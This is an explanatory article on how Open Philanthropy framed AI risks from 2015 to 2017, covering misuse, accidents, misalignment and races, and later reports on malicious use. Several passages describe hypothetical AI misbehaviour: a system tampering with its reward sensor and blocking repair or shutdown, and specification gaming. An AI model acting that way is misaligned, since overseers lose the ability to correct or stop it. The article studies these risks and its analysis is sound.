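# Misuse, power and race risks in Open Philanthropy's early case for funding work on advanced AI

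## Open Philanthropy and AI risk giving in 2015

Open Philanthropy was a large American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2015 and 2016, when only a few small institutes worked on the subject, its staff investigated the potential dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and decided to make them a priority. They distinguished two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. People might deliberately use it to do great harm or seize power, or an AI system might cause great harm that nobody intended, typically because it pursued the wrong goal. Open Philanthropy's early case for funding work on AI also included worries about shifts of power between states and races to build AI first.

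### From GiveWell to an independent grantmaker

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to recommend charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell added a research arm, GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of giving in any sector. GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partners adopted the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Open Philanthropy said at the time that this was partly because the work was becoming very different from GiveWell's search for evidence-backed charities that serve the global poor.

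Open Philanthropy formally separated from GiveWell on 1 June 2017. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that GiveWell had a reputation for thorough and fairly uncontroversial work, while Open Philanthropy made far more debatable bets, and that the shared name had led some people to misunderstand what sort of project Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. The new body was a limited liability company that employed staff and recommended grants. The money came from Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, so an "Open Philanthropy grant" is, strictly speaking, a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2017. Its focus areas included AI, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research. When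 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and wanted to do the same for other donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The organisation compares whole causes on three criteria before it looks for particular grants. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and it matters because an extra dollar usually goes further where few others give. Tractability is how much further progress philanthropic funding can bring about. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky rated AI extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and only "reasonable" on tractability. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because the technology might be more than a century away and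 early work on its risks could easily be futile.

Open Philanthropy could accept that doubt because it practiced what it called hits-based giving, which means accepting a high chance of failure in exchange for a small chance of an enormous success. It was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail. In April 2016 it illustrated the reasoning with two hypothetical grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, the two have the same expected value and are equally attractive. In practice the staff could seldom calculate like this, so they asked how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals, and how much damage it could do if it were misguided. This method gives great weight to extreme scenarios, and its results depend heavily on the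 probabilities assigned to them.

Open Philanthropy classed AI as a global catastrophic risk. In 2014 its *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* described such risks as those that could change the very long-term course of humanity for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to human extinction. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2015 that others in the field often reserved the term for events that kill a substantial fraction of the world's population without wiping it out. The difference matters for AI because, under Open Philanthropy's definition, a tyranny that lasted for centuries could count as a global catastrophe even if its founders took power without a massacre.

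### Transformative AI and the 10% forecast

Karnofsky wanted a term for AI that matters because of what it does to the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. That leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition under which any one of three conditions is enough:

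- AI systems can carry out, without human help, all the work that human scientists would do to develop some other technology, and that technology becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

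This is looser than the other terms then in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reserved "superintelligence" for an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain, and "artificial general intelligence" meant a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. A system that was superb at reading scientific papers and designing experiments but poor at everything else would meet neither definition, though it could still be transformative.

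The condition about surveillance and weapons in Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI leaves room for dangers in which every AI system behaves as its owners wish. One of his examples was a dramatic leap in surveillance, which might come from AI that reduces the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, though he added that whether this would count as transformative depended on the details. The AI in this example doesn't need aims of its own. The harm may come entirely from software doing exactly what the ministry that bought it wants. Karnofsky did not draw this conclusion in the post, which left out risks.

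He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He called that view moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also produce an estimate of 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would produce an estimate of 1% or more.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the public evidence was weak. In the survey he considered most useful, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034. Karnofsky had major reservations about these results, mainly because he believed the respondents had answered more or less off the cuff. He also suspected that people who take part in such surveys are unusually enthusiastic about the technology.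 He learned little from attempts to estimate when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain.

He relied mostly on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were compiling a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people seem to manage but that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three other researchers later joined them. The list was not clearly long. Many of the problems might share solutions, and none clearly required many breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Taken together, the compilers' estimates suggested a probability of at least 10%.

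Karnofsky conceded that his friends were not a representative sample and that he could not publish the conversations, so he did not expect to convince outsiders. He also addressed the suspicion that "10%" is just what people say when they have no idea. He gave 5% or less to some other striking propositions, such as that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, and he said that a longer and more varied list of open problems could have brought his AI figure much lower. This seems a fair defence against the charge of pure guesswork, but it helps outsiders less, because they still have to trust his choice of advisers.

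Karnofsky wrote that AI would still have been a focus area, though a lower priority, if the forecast chance within 20 years had been negligible. The numbers were his own, but he thought his views were fairly representative of his colleagues'. *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, which Open Philanthropy staff compiled later, states that the organization had no institutional view on AI.

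### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI, or technology developed with it, to do great harm or seize power. A small-scale example is a swindler who uses software to imitate a woman's voice on the telephone and ask her father for money. The danger comes from the swindler's intention and not from a fault in the software, so a better-built program would only make him more effective.

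Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes great harm that nobody intended. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report, mentions a small-scale precedent from finance. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading contributed to a plunge in American share prices that reversed within minutes. Steinhardt worried that as such systems grow more complex and take over more important decisions, in government as well as in markets, people may lose the ability to understand them or step in.

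Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or operators want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that scores a point for every gram of dust it picks up can score very well by emptying its bag onto the carpet and starting again. This meets the goal its manufacturer wrote down but not the one the manufacturer had in mind.

Karnofsky gave a version with higher stakes, about reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns to behave in whatever way brings it the most numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had built a program of this type that played Atari games, with the game score as its reward. Such a program can do little inside a video game except play. A far more capable system acting in the wider world could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward so that the sensor always showed the maximum, and then prevent people for as long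 as possible from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would be a valid solution to the mathematical problem that the designers posed. The behaviour may also be hard to catch in advance, because it might not appear until a system is quite sophisticated.

Misalignment is the main source of accident risk in these documents, but not the only one. A system with a sensible goal can still do harm if its surroundings change and it fails to notice. Alignment also doesn't determine whether AI does good. In a remark reprinted in Open Philanthropy's list of key writings, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI there in later years, said that perfect alignment only means that AI systems will not want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent. If the designers work for a dictator, a perfectly aligned system could be more dangerous than a misaligned one.

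### The field in 2015

When Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk, two institutes did most of the work dedicated to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied the mathematical foundations of safe AI and took in $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, had a 2013 budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million). Open Philanthropy also listed three newcomers for which it had no figures: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute in Boston, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

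AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that the whole field spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at FHI and MIRI, and about $3.3 million in 2015. The 2014 total is lower than the two institutes' combined budgets, presumably in part because FHI also studied other threats to humanity and the estimate covers only work on AI. The estimate also excludes mainstream computer science that might prove useful for safety, and research on nearer-term AI policy. The figures for industry are rough guesses that assume $300,000 per researcher. Even if actual spending was several times higher, the field was very small.

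Much of the outside attention to this risk came from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and could become an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. In his best-known example, a factory AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this story unlikely but the general pattern plausible. They stressed that the AI pursues a precise but flawed goal and takes resources humans need because they are useful for that goal, so it need not misunderstand anyone to cause harm. The staff looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for such risks and found those they came across largely unconvincing, since many critics were attacking the idea of conscious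 machines with hostile emotions, which Bostrom's argument does not require.

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group under the MIT professor Max Tegmark, held a conference on AI risk and followed it with an open letter, signed by prominent AI researchers, that called for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then announced $10 million for such research, which the institute would distribute as grants. This was nearly six times what the field had spent in 2014. Some 300 applicants asked for a total of about $100 million. Open Philanthropy had paused its own investigation to wait for the conference, and two people attended on its behalf. Early in 2015 it called the event a major update and rated AI a highly important cause, though it still ranked biosecurity first and was unsure how much another funder could add after Musk's gift. A year later, Karnofsky reported that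 Musk had turned his attention and much of his funding to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and that Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of similar size concentrating on these risks.

In that early update, the staff described the subject as the risk of "unintended consequences" from AI, a phrase that suggests accidents. The cause report they finished later in 2015 added the risks of AI being used for weapons and social control, which neither MIRI nor FHI had made a major focus and which had received much less analysis than loss of control.

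## How the documents of 2015 to 2017 divided the risks

Open Philanthropy classified the dangers of AI in three different ways in about two years. In the August 2015 cause report, the staff separated AI that escapes human control from AI that people use for war and repression. In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky instead divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and a leftover class for harms such as mass unemployment. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the program officer in charge of AI risk, contrasted what governments and companies might do about AI with the ways AI systems might fail their operators. Coverage of rivalry between states and companies changed the most, from one paragraph in 2015 to one sentence in 2016 and most of a class in 2017.

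### Loss of control beside war and surveillance

The staff called the 2015 report a shallow investigation, a brief look meant to help them choose what to study further. One section, "Loss of control of advanced agents", is about AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals. Another, "Peace, security, and privacy", is about the use of AI for weapons and social control.

The argument about loss of control is much the longer of the two. Alongside Bostrom's scenarios, Open Philanthropy's staff compared humans with other animals. Humans plausibly came to dominate the biosphere because of their intellectual advantages, and the welfare of other species now often depends on what people decide, even when people mean them no harm. AI agents far more powerful than people could leave humanity in a similar position. The staff added that evolution had relatively little time to separate humans from their hominid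 ancestors, so the difference in intelligence may be small on some absolute scale even though its consequences were enormous. They credited these arguments to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and admitted that they had not documented the factual claims behind them.

Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford and one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, gave more technical reasons. Engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it has only a few jobs, mainly to stay standing, and because they understand properties such as tensile strength. An advanced AI system might have a vast range of jobs, and its abilities might change too fast for trial and error. Steinhardt also thought that values would be harder for machines to learn than facts. A system with false beliefs has a chance to correct them when its predictions fail, but one with the wrong values may predict everything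 perfectly and never encounter evidence of its mistake.

The section on peace, security and privacy has three examples. Surveillance would probably be the first to arrive, since governments could soon use machine learning to analyse the vast amounts of data they already collect.

The second example was cyberattacks, which Steinhardt discussed in a footnote. With more and more physical devices connected to the internet, a small group with AI software might, for instance, hack large numbers of cars and use them as weapons, which could quickly bring a decisive military advantage. Few people would need to take part, so the plan would be hard to detect in advance. Governments would also struggle to control who had the software, because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, requires no particular raw material. A group with little computing power of its own could start by building a botnet, a network of hijacked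 computers. The largest known at the time had spanned 30 million machines.

The remaining example is an advanced AI system that might greatly improve a country's military strategy or even automate it. The staff thought this would have different strategic implications from autonomous weapons. Merely expecting a rival to acquire such a system could destabilise relations between countries, including nuclear deterrence. The staff did not explain how. One plausible explanation is that deterrence lasts only while each side believes it could retaliate after an attack, so a government that expects to lose this ability has a reason to act before that happens.

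Both sections list the same superhuman abilities: programming, strategic planning, social influence, cybersecurity, and research and development. In the section on loss of control, an AI agent uses them to gain power over people, while in the section on peace and security, a government or some other organisation does so. The technology could be the same in both cases, which differ in who directs it.

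The staff judged that weaponisation and social control were potentially as important as loss of control, though MIRI and FHI had not focused on them. This judgement came from a conversation with Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. According to footnotes, he reviewed the section and approved the paragraph containing this judgement and the one about surveillance. He also suggested that the danger to relations between states might be one of the most serious and understudied risks of advanced AI, and potentially one of the hardest to address.

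The claim that intentional misuse mattered as much as loss of control had weak support. It depended largely on the opinion of one well-informed adviser, whereas a whole book supported the concern about loss of control. The staff seem to have known this, since Open Philanthropy listed the relative size of the two risks among its questions for further research. They also wanted to know whether a funder could borrow methods from nuclear weapons policy.

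The staff's own list of uncertainties contains a better argument for taking misuse seriously. Losing control of an AI system would seem to require one that has a very broad understanding of the world and works as an agent, meaning that it considers possible actions, predicts their consequences and chooses the ones that score best. The staff thought that narrower systems, or tools that do not work as agents, might well come first. A ministry could read everybody's messages with a narrow tool. The argument about misuse therefore requires fewer assumptions about the technology, but more about the people who will own it.

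The suggested remedies still mainly addressed accidents. Amodei and Steinhardt highlighted research on teaching machines values, making their decisions easier to understand, and enabling them to handle unfamiliar situations. They also wanted better user interfaces and systems that could detect when their own predictions were unreliable. The staff thought sustained progress in these areas could reduce the risk of unintended consequences, including loss of control, but found it hard to know in advance whether it would. Their policy questions, such as whether to ban some autonomous weapons, came mainly from the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals.

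### Misuse, accidents and other risks

By May 2016 Karnofsky was sorting the risks into broader classes than the cause report's section headings, starting with misuse. He wrote that AI could speed up the development of some enormously powerful technology, which might then fall into the hands of authoritarians, terrorists or "other power-seeking individuals or institutions". He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent. Karnofsky used "power-seeking" to describe people, though later writing on AI safety often uses it for AI systems that gather power for themselves. A coup by generals with AI-designed weapons would count as misuse in his scheme. He added that such scenarios should not dominate anyone's view of AI, any more than they should for other powerful technologies.

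He traced accidents to technical failures, such as badly specified goals and changes in circumstances that a system does not notice. Testers can easily miss such faults, because harmful behaviour may look like a clever solution at first, and some of it may emerge only in complicated real situations that no laboratory has reproduced.

In his discussion of accidents, Karnofsky wrote that if institutions ended up "racing" to deploy powerful AI systems, there could be a significant risk that they would not take sufficient precautions. For example, a company might find a fault in a new system a week before launch and need three months to repair it. If a competitor is ready to launch now, the company may release its system with the fault rather than fall behind.

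The 2016 post puts power-seeking by people under misuse and treats racing as one cause of accidents, not as a separate risk. It leaves out the danger that Amodei had called understudied. Karnofsky wanted researchers to consider how governments, companies and individual scientists should react as AI developed. Such research could have included the risk of war, but he did not mention nuclear deterrence or a pre-emptive attack.

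Karnofsky is more pessimistic about reward tampering than the 2015 report. In 2015 the staff had mentioned, as a possible reason for comfort, that a system might hack itself and set its own reward to the maximum instead of doing anything catastrophic. In Karnofsky's version, the system also tries to avoid being shut down or repaired. The difference depends on whether the system aims only for a high reward now or also aims to keep it high in future. If it aims to keep it high, people who can switch it off are a threat to its reward, and the apparently harmless failure could become dangerous.

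Karnofsky had a rough impression that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, partly because he expected people to take measures against it. He thought such an accident was plausible only with certain kinds of AI, not with everything he would call transformative. He had also heard very different opinions about the size of the risk, and said he could imagine changing his mind significantly within about a year. He gave no comparable estimate for misuse. He listed both accidents and misuse among the highest-stakes risks, but did not say which was larger.

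Job loss and inequality came lower. Karnofsky put them under "other risks", which arise from the widespread use of AI and not from a particular accident or act of misuse. He gave three reasons for being less likely to focus on them:

- They would probably develop gradually, which would give people opportunities to respond.
- The damage would be less extreme and less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
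- They were somewhat less neglected than misuse and accidents.

Karnofsky called this ranking tentative and said it could easily change. The point about gradual development looks the least secure, because he also warned that AI might improve rapidly and unexpectedly if a few conceptual breakthroughs turned out to have very general applications. Society would then have less time to prepare, and every class of risk could become worse, including the economic ones. His forecast of transformative AI had relied partly on the same possibility. If AI arrived early for this reason, it would also be more likely to surprise people.

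### Strategic and misalignment risks

Dewey started from the idea that AI might come to do most of what humans do in the world. He showed a chart of energy use during the Industrial Revolution, in which traditional fuels shrink to a small share of the total as new sources take over. If human influence shifts to AI in a similar way, it matters a great deal who directs the AI systems and whether they follow instructions. Dewey's two classes of risk correspond roughly to these concerns.

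Strategic risks, in Dewey's sense, come from how the world's most influential actors react to the prospect of transformative AI and how they choose to use it. If governments realise that AI could greatly increase or reduce their influence, they might start an arms race or attack a rival before it gets ahead. Companies might race as well. A government or company that gained a strong lead could use it against the interests of most people, for instance by changing how resources and rights are distributed. Dewey classified this as misuse and included it in strategic risk.

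The word "prospect" widens the range of possible disasters. Two countries could go to war over an AI system that neither ever builds, whereas misuse in Karnofsky's sense requires someone to have the technology first.

Misalignment risks arise when people rely on influential AI systems but cannot make them reliably pursue their operators' objectives. Dewey illustrated the problem with a picture of a panda altered to make an image-recognition system misclassify it, a mistake no human would make. He stressed that this fragility was a simple example and far from the whole problem.

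Dewey, much like Karnofsky a year earlier, argued that a race could greatly increase the risk of a malfunction, because a developer that spends time and money on safety has less to spend on winning. But he grouped racing with the decisions that start it, rather than with the accidents it might cause, as Karnofsky had. This matters to a funder because a better training method may prevent a particular malfunction but will not get two governments to slow down.

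Dewey discussed strategic risks first because he thought the effective altruism community had historically emphasised them less. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many people then studying AI risk belonged to it. *OpenAI General Support* (2017), an Open Philanthropy grant page, still used the older terms rather than Dewey's, summing up the risks as unintended consequences and deliberate misuse.

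None of the three texts covers every scenario in the table below, so some of the placements follow from the definitions alone.

| Scenario | 2015 cause report | May 2016 post | 2017 talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses a weapon that AI helped to design | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse | No clear class, since strategic risks concern major actors |
| An authoritarian state uses AI to watch its whole population | Peace, security, and privacy | Misuse | Strategic, if the state is exploiting a lead in AI |
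| A state attacks before its rival gains military AI | Peace, security, and privacy | No clear class | Strategic |
| A firm skips safety tests in order to launch first | No mention of races; a resulting failure could be loss of control | Accident, with racing as a cause | Strategic, with a higher risk of malfunction as a result |
| An AI system tampers with its own reward | Loss of control, though perhaps harmless | Accident | Misalignment |
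| Automation puts a large part of the workforce out of a job | Other potential concerns | Other risks | No clear class |

The pre-emptive attack fits badly into the 2016 classes because the attacker may not use AI at all. If it bombs a rival's data centres with ordinary aircraft, nobody has misused AI and no AI system has malfunctioned. "Other risks" is a poor fit too, because Karnofsky defined that class by the widespread use of AI, and the attacker aims to strike before the rival's system is in use. The attack fits easily into Dewey's classes, but the lone terrorist does not, because such a person is unlikely to be one of the world's most influential actors. This is a serious omission for a funder worried about engineered diseases.

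### Why the 2016 case favoured work on accidents

Karnofsky considered both misuse and accidents important enough to deserve priority, but he did not treat them equally when he discussed what a philanthropist could usefully do about them.

Karnofsky had once believed that early technical work would almost certainly be wasted, because future AI methods would differ too much from current ones. He changed his mind partly because he now saw a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which left less time for the methods to change. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that there were already plenty of relevant problems to work on. Open Philanthropy's post lists many of them, such as building systems that learn what people value from how they behave, building systems that avoid actions with unreasonably far-reaching effects, and detecting when a system is receiving inputs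 unlike those it trained on. In June, he added a link to a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for readers who wanted more.

He was far more tentative about misuse, writing that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful work to do. He wanted institutions with strong policy expertise to think through different scenarios and work with AI researchers to identify early signs that any one of them was becoming more likely. He thought the misuse of drones and advanced surveillance might be a good place to start. But he had no list of misuse problems to match the technical one, and his staff had only begun to discuss which kinds of misuse should concern them most. He also feared that people funded to talk about misuse might encourage premature regulation.

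Karnofsky also argued that technical work could indirectly help with misuse, by helping people decide how much attention misuse deserved. Researchers disagreed widely about how serious accidents were. If researchers found highly promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn their attention to misuse, and if they found that accidents were a large and difficult problem, further work on accidents would be extremely valuable.

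This is a reasonable argument for doing some technical research early, but a less convincing one for delaying work on misuse. Preventing misuse may also take years of preparation, and research on accidents will not show how to do it. Success against accidents could even make misuse more dangerous just as people begin to think about it, because better-aligned systems would also serve a dictator better. Karnofsky did include analysis of policy and strategy, with misuse among its subjects, in the list of work he expected to fund, and he did not propose stopping work on misuse in the meantime.

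Whom the staff consulted probably reinforced the difference. Before writing the post, Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside their existing circle to talk, and 25 had done so. About three quarters of the 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. The staff looked for sceptics and found fewer strong ones than they had expected, though a few prominent researchers they thought were probably highly sceptical declined to talk. Most who did talk had not spent much time on the risks. The post describes no similar round of conversations with specialists in diplomacy, policing or war. Machine learning researchers were well placed to judge which technical problems looked solvable, but they had no special knowledge of how a dictatorship might use surveillance.

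Dewey reported a similar difference in 2017, when he was much clearer about how to build up research on misalignment than on strategy.

### The worry about an echo chamber

One of Karnofsky's reservations was that he and his colleagues might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing their belief that AI risk was important. He did not consider the problem fatal, but he said it remained a concern.

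Amodei did much more than comment on drafts. In 2015 he joined the panel that reviewed applications for the Future of Life Institute's research grants, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, which the staff believed would not have happened without him, and four of those received grants. Dewey, who had helped run the competition, then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. He had previously worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI.

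By March 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he and Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher who advised it, shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Because of these ties, agreement among Karnofsky's advisers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers, though the ties don't make the advice wrong.

Karnofsky's own history is some evidence that he did not simply absorb his friends' opinions. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that he first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and published a long critique of them in 2012. He had assumed that experts somewhere had strong counterarguments and were not bothering to reply. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley,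 agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. He concluded that the experts he had been waiting for did not exist, because no established field covered the subject.

Once Karnofsky stopped treating the silence of outside experts as evidence against an idea, he gave more weight to ideas that effective altruists took seriously. He may well have been right to do so, but it removed a check on his judgement and made errors shared by that community harder to notice. His account of how he changed his mind is mostly about machines with the wrong values, the problem that MIRI and Bostrom had pressed on him for years.

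However, the advisers did not all push in that direction. Amodei, who was as close to Karnofsky as anyone, had drawn the staff's attention to the danger of conflict between states. If the small circle distorted the 2016 case, it probably did so more by making accidents look easier to work on than by hiding misuse. Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt could name unsolved problems in machine learning from their own work, but Karnofsky had no comparable group of friends who studied deterrence or arms control.

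## Misuse: powerful technology in the wrong hands

In Open Philanthropy's May 2016 post, Karnofsky spent only a few sentences on how misuse could lead to a global catastrophe. He did not divide the argument into steps, but it needs at least five:

1. AI greatly speeds up scientific research.
2. The research produces a technology with enormous power to destroy or control.
3. People who want to do harm get hold of this technology and learn to use it.
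4. Defences against it fail.
5. The damage is vast or permanent.

A catastrophe requires all five steps, so their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If hostile people were certain to obtain and master the technology, the chance would double to about 6%, and if they could not do so it would fall to zero. Much of the later debate is about this step, particularly how far AI helps people who could not otherwise build a weapon.

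### What each step requires

AI can speed up research only where thinking is the slow part. A better-designed drug trial still takes two years if the patients need two years to get better or worse. Karnofsky thought the worst damage would occur only if AI sped up a powerful enough technology by a large enough amount, and he thought none of the risks he described applied to the AI systems of 2016.

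The new technology also has to favour attackers, which most discoveries don't. Karnofsky did not name such a technology, which makes his argument hard to refute. It is also hard to act on, because nobody can guard a dangerous material or machine before knowing what it is.

Whether an actor can misuse the technology depends on its access, skill and intent. A government that funds the research may already have access and skill, so its intent matters most. A terrorist group has the intent but may lack a laboratory and anyone who can run an experiment. AI might supply some of the missing skill, but not the laboratory. Controls on materials could therefore stop a terrorist group but not a government that already has access.

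Defenders can use AI too, and they may have more money and better computers. Karnofsky expected that when transformative AI was very close, many people would be intensely aware of its dangers and work to reduce them. But some defences take a long time to build. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy asked two experts whether any computer security research was attracting little investment because it wasn't urgent, even though it might take decades and matter a great deal once AI was far more advanced. It published notices of both conversations, *Jacob Steinhardt, Graduate Student in Artificial Intelligence, Stanford University* (2015) and *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015).

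The damage from misuse can be vast without being permanent, as with an engineered disease that kills a large part of humanity within a year and then dies out. A lasting tyranny could do permanent damage on a smaller scale.

Karnofsky warned against letting misuse dominate people's thinking about AI because he expected the technology to do far more good than harm, for instance by improving medical diagnosis, preventing traffic accidents and speeding up research into clean energy. Criminals also use cars and telephones, but few people regard either as mainly a tool for crime.

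The warning is in tension with hits-based giving, though, because a funder that compares expected values will find it hard to keep nearly limitless damage from dominating its calculations. Karnofsky did not explain how to reconcile the two. He may have meant only that the public should keep the benefits in mind while a few specialists prepare for the worst.

He feared premature regulation because the people Open Philanthropy might fund would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to their subject. He thought early rules could slow useful work or drive research underground or abroad, and he was open to funding analysts who would argue against regulation for the foreseeable future. Seven years later, a critic accused Open Philanthropy's grantees of overstating their subject, much as he had feared.

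### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made the general worry about misuse more specific by cataloguing particular attacks. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy as well as Amodei, Steinhardt and Eckersley. A grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for part of the work.

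The report covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that might plausibly arrive within five years. It also covers only cases in which an attacker means to undermine someone else's security. This excludes races between developers and unplanned wars, although the report describes such dangers as real, important and urgent. Because of the short horizon, the attacks it describes involve a criminal or a government using AI as a tool and do not depend on AI inventing anything.

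Brundage and colleagues predicted three changes, one of which was that existing attacks would become cheaper. An AI system can often do a task for less than a person would charge, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Their main example was phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to get money or passwords. Ordinary phishers send the same message to huge numbers of people and make a profit even though very few fall for it. "Spear phishers" research each victim and write a personal message, which works better but takes skilled labour. If software does the research and writing, attackers can send convincing personal messages to many people, and may not even need to speak their victims' languages.

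AI would also make new attacks possible. It could imitate a stranger's voice convincingly, which few people can do, or steer every drone in a large swarm, which no team of people could do. Other attacks would exploit the weaknesses of AI itself. For example, an attacker who changes a few pixels in the image of a stop sign may cause a self-driving car to mistake it for something else. Since identical systems make identical mistakes, the same trick could cause many vehicles to fail at once.

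The third prediction was that attacks would typically become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace, and would more often exploit flaws in AI systems. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb kills a finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where the buyer paid cash, and have no further leads. The killer in such a case never has to face the victim, and Brundage and colleagues thought this distance could make more people willing to attack, so AI might affect intent as well as skill.

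They sorted the attacks by what the attacker threatens:

| Kind of security | Existing attacks that AI could expand | New attacks that AI could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Personalised fraud and other hacking that takes a lot of labour | Imitated voices, automated hacking, corruption of the data that AI systems learn from |
| Physical | Attacks with drones and other machines | Swarms of thousands of tiny drones, deliberate crashes of self-driving vehicles |
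| Political | Surveillance, propaganda, faked videos | Manipulation based on automated analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

Biological weapons, which later became the most common example of AI misuse, are not among the report's three domains.

Brundage and colleagues were also more specific than Karnofsky about defence. They expected governments and big companies to adopt good defences first, because they have the most to lose, so the most destructive attacks would be the least likely. Small businesses, poorer states and private individuals would remain exposed unless someone built protection into the products they already used. The group thought it would be harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. Their pessimistic outcome was a constant run of small and medium-sized attacks that wears away trust within and between countries, which would be far less severe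 than nearly limitless damage.

AI might help the police detect plots early, but they noted one important exception. Early detection would do nothing to prevent abuses by authoritarian states, where the institution that is supposed to provide the defence is the attacker.

### The dispute over the bioweapons evidence

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI systems help people carry out existing kinds of attacks. The results mainly concern skill and access, and provide little evidence about whether AI will speed up science enough to produce some new and terrible technology. Nobody has shown that the systems tested meet the 2016 definition of transformative AI.

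Biology has attracted the most alarm. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a glance at the headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within anyone's reach.

In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn proposed that such an argument must at least show that a chatbot provides information people can't easily find elsewhere, such as in a textbook or on the internet. It must also show that a lack of information is one of the main things preventing people from making biological weapons. A better source of information would hardly matter if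 the main obstacle were equipment or years of development work.

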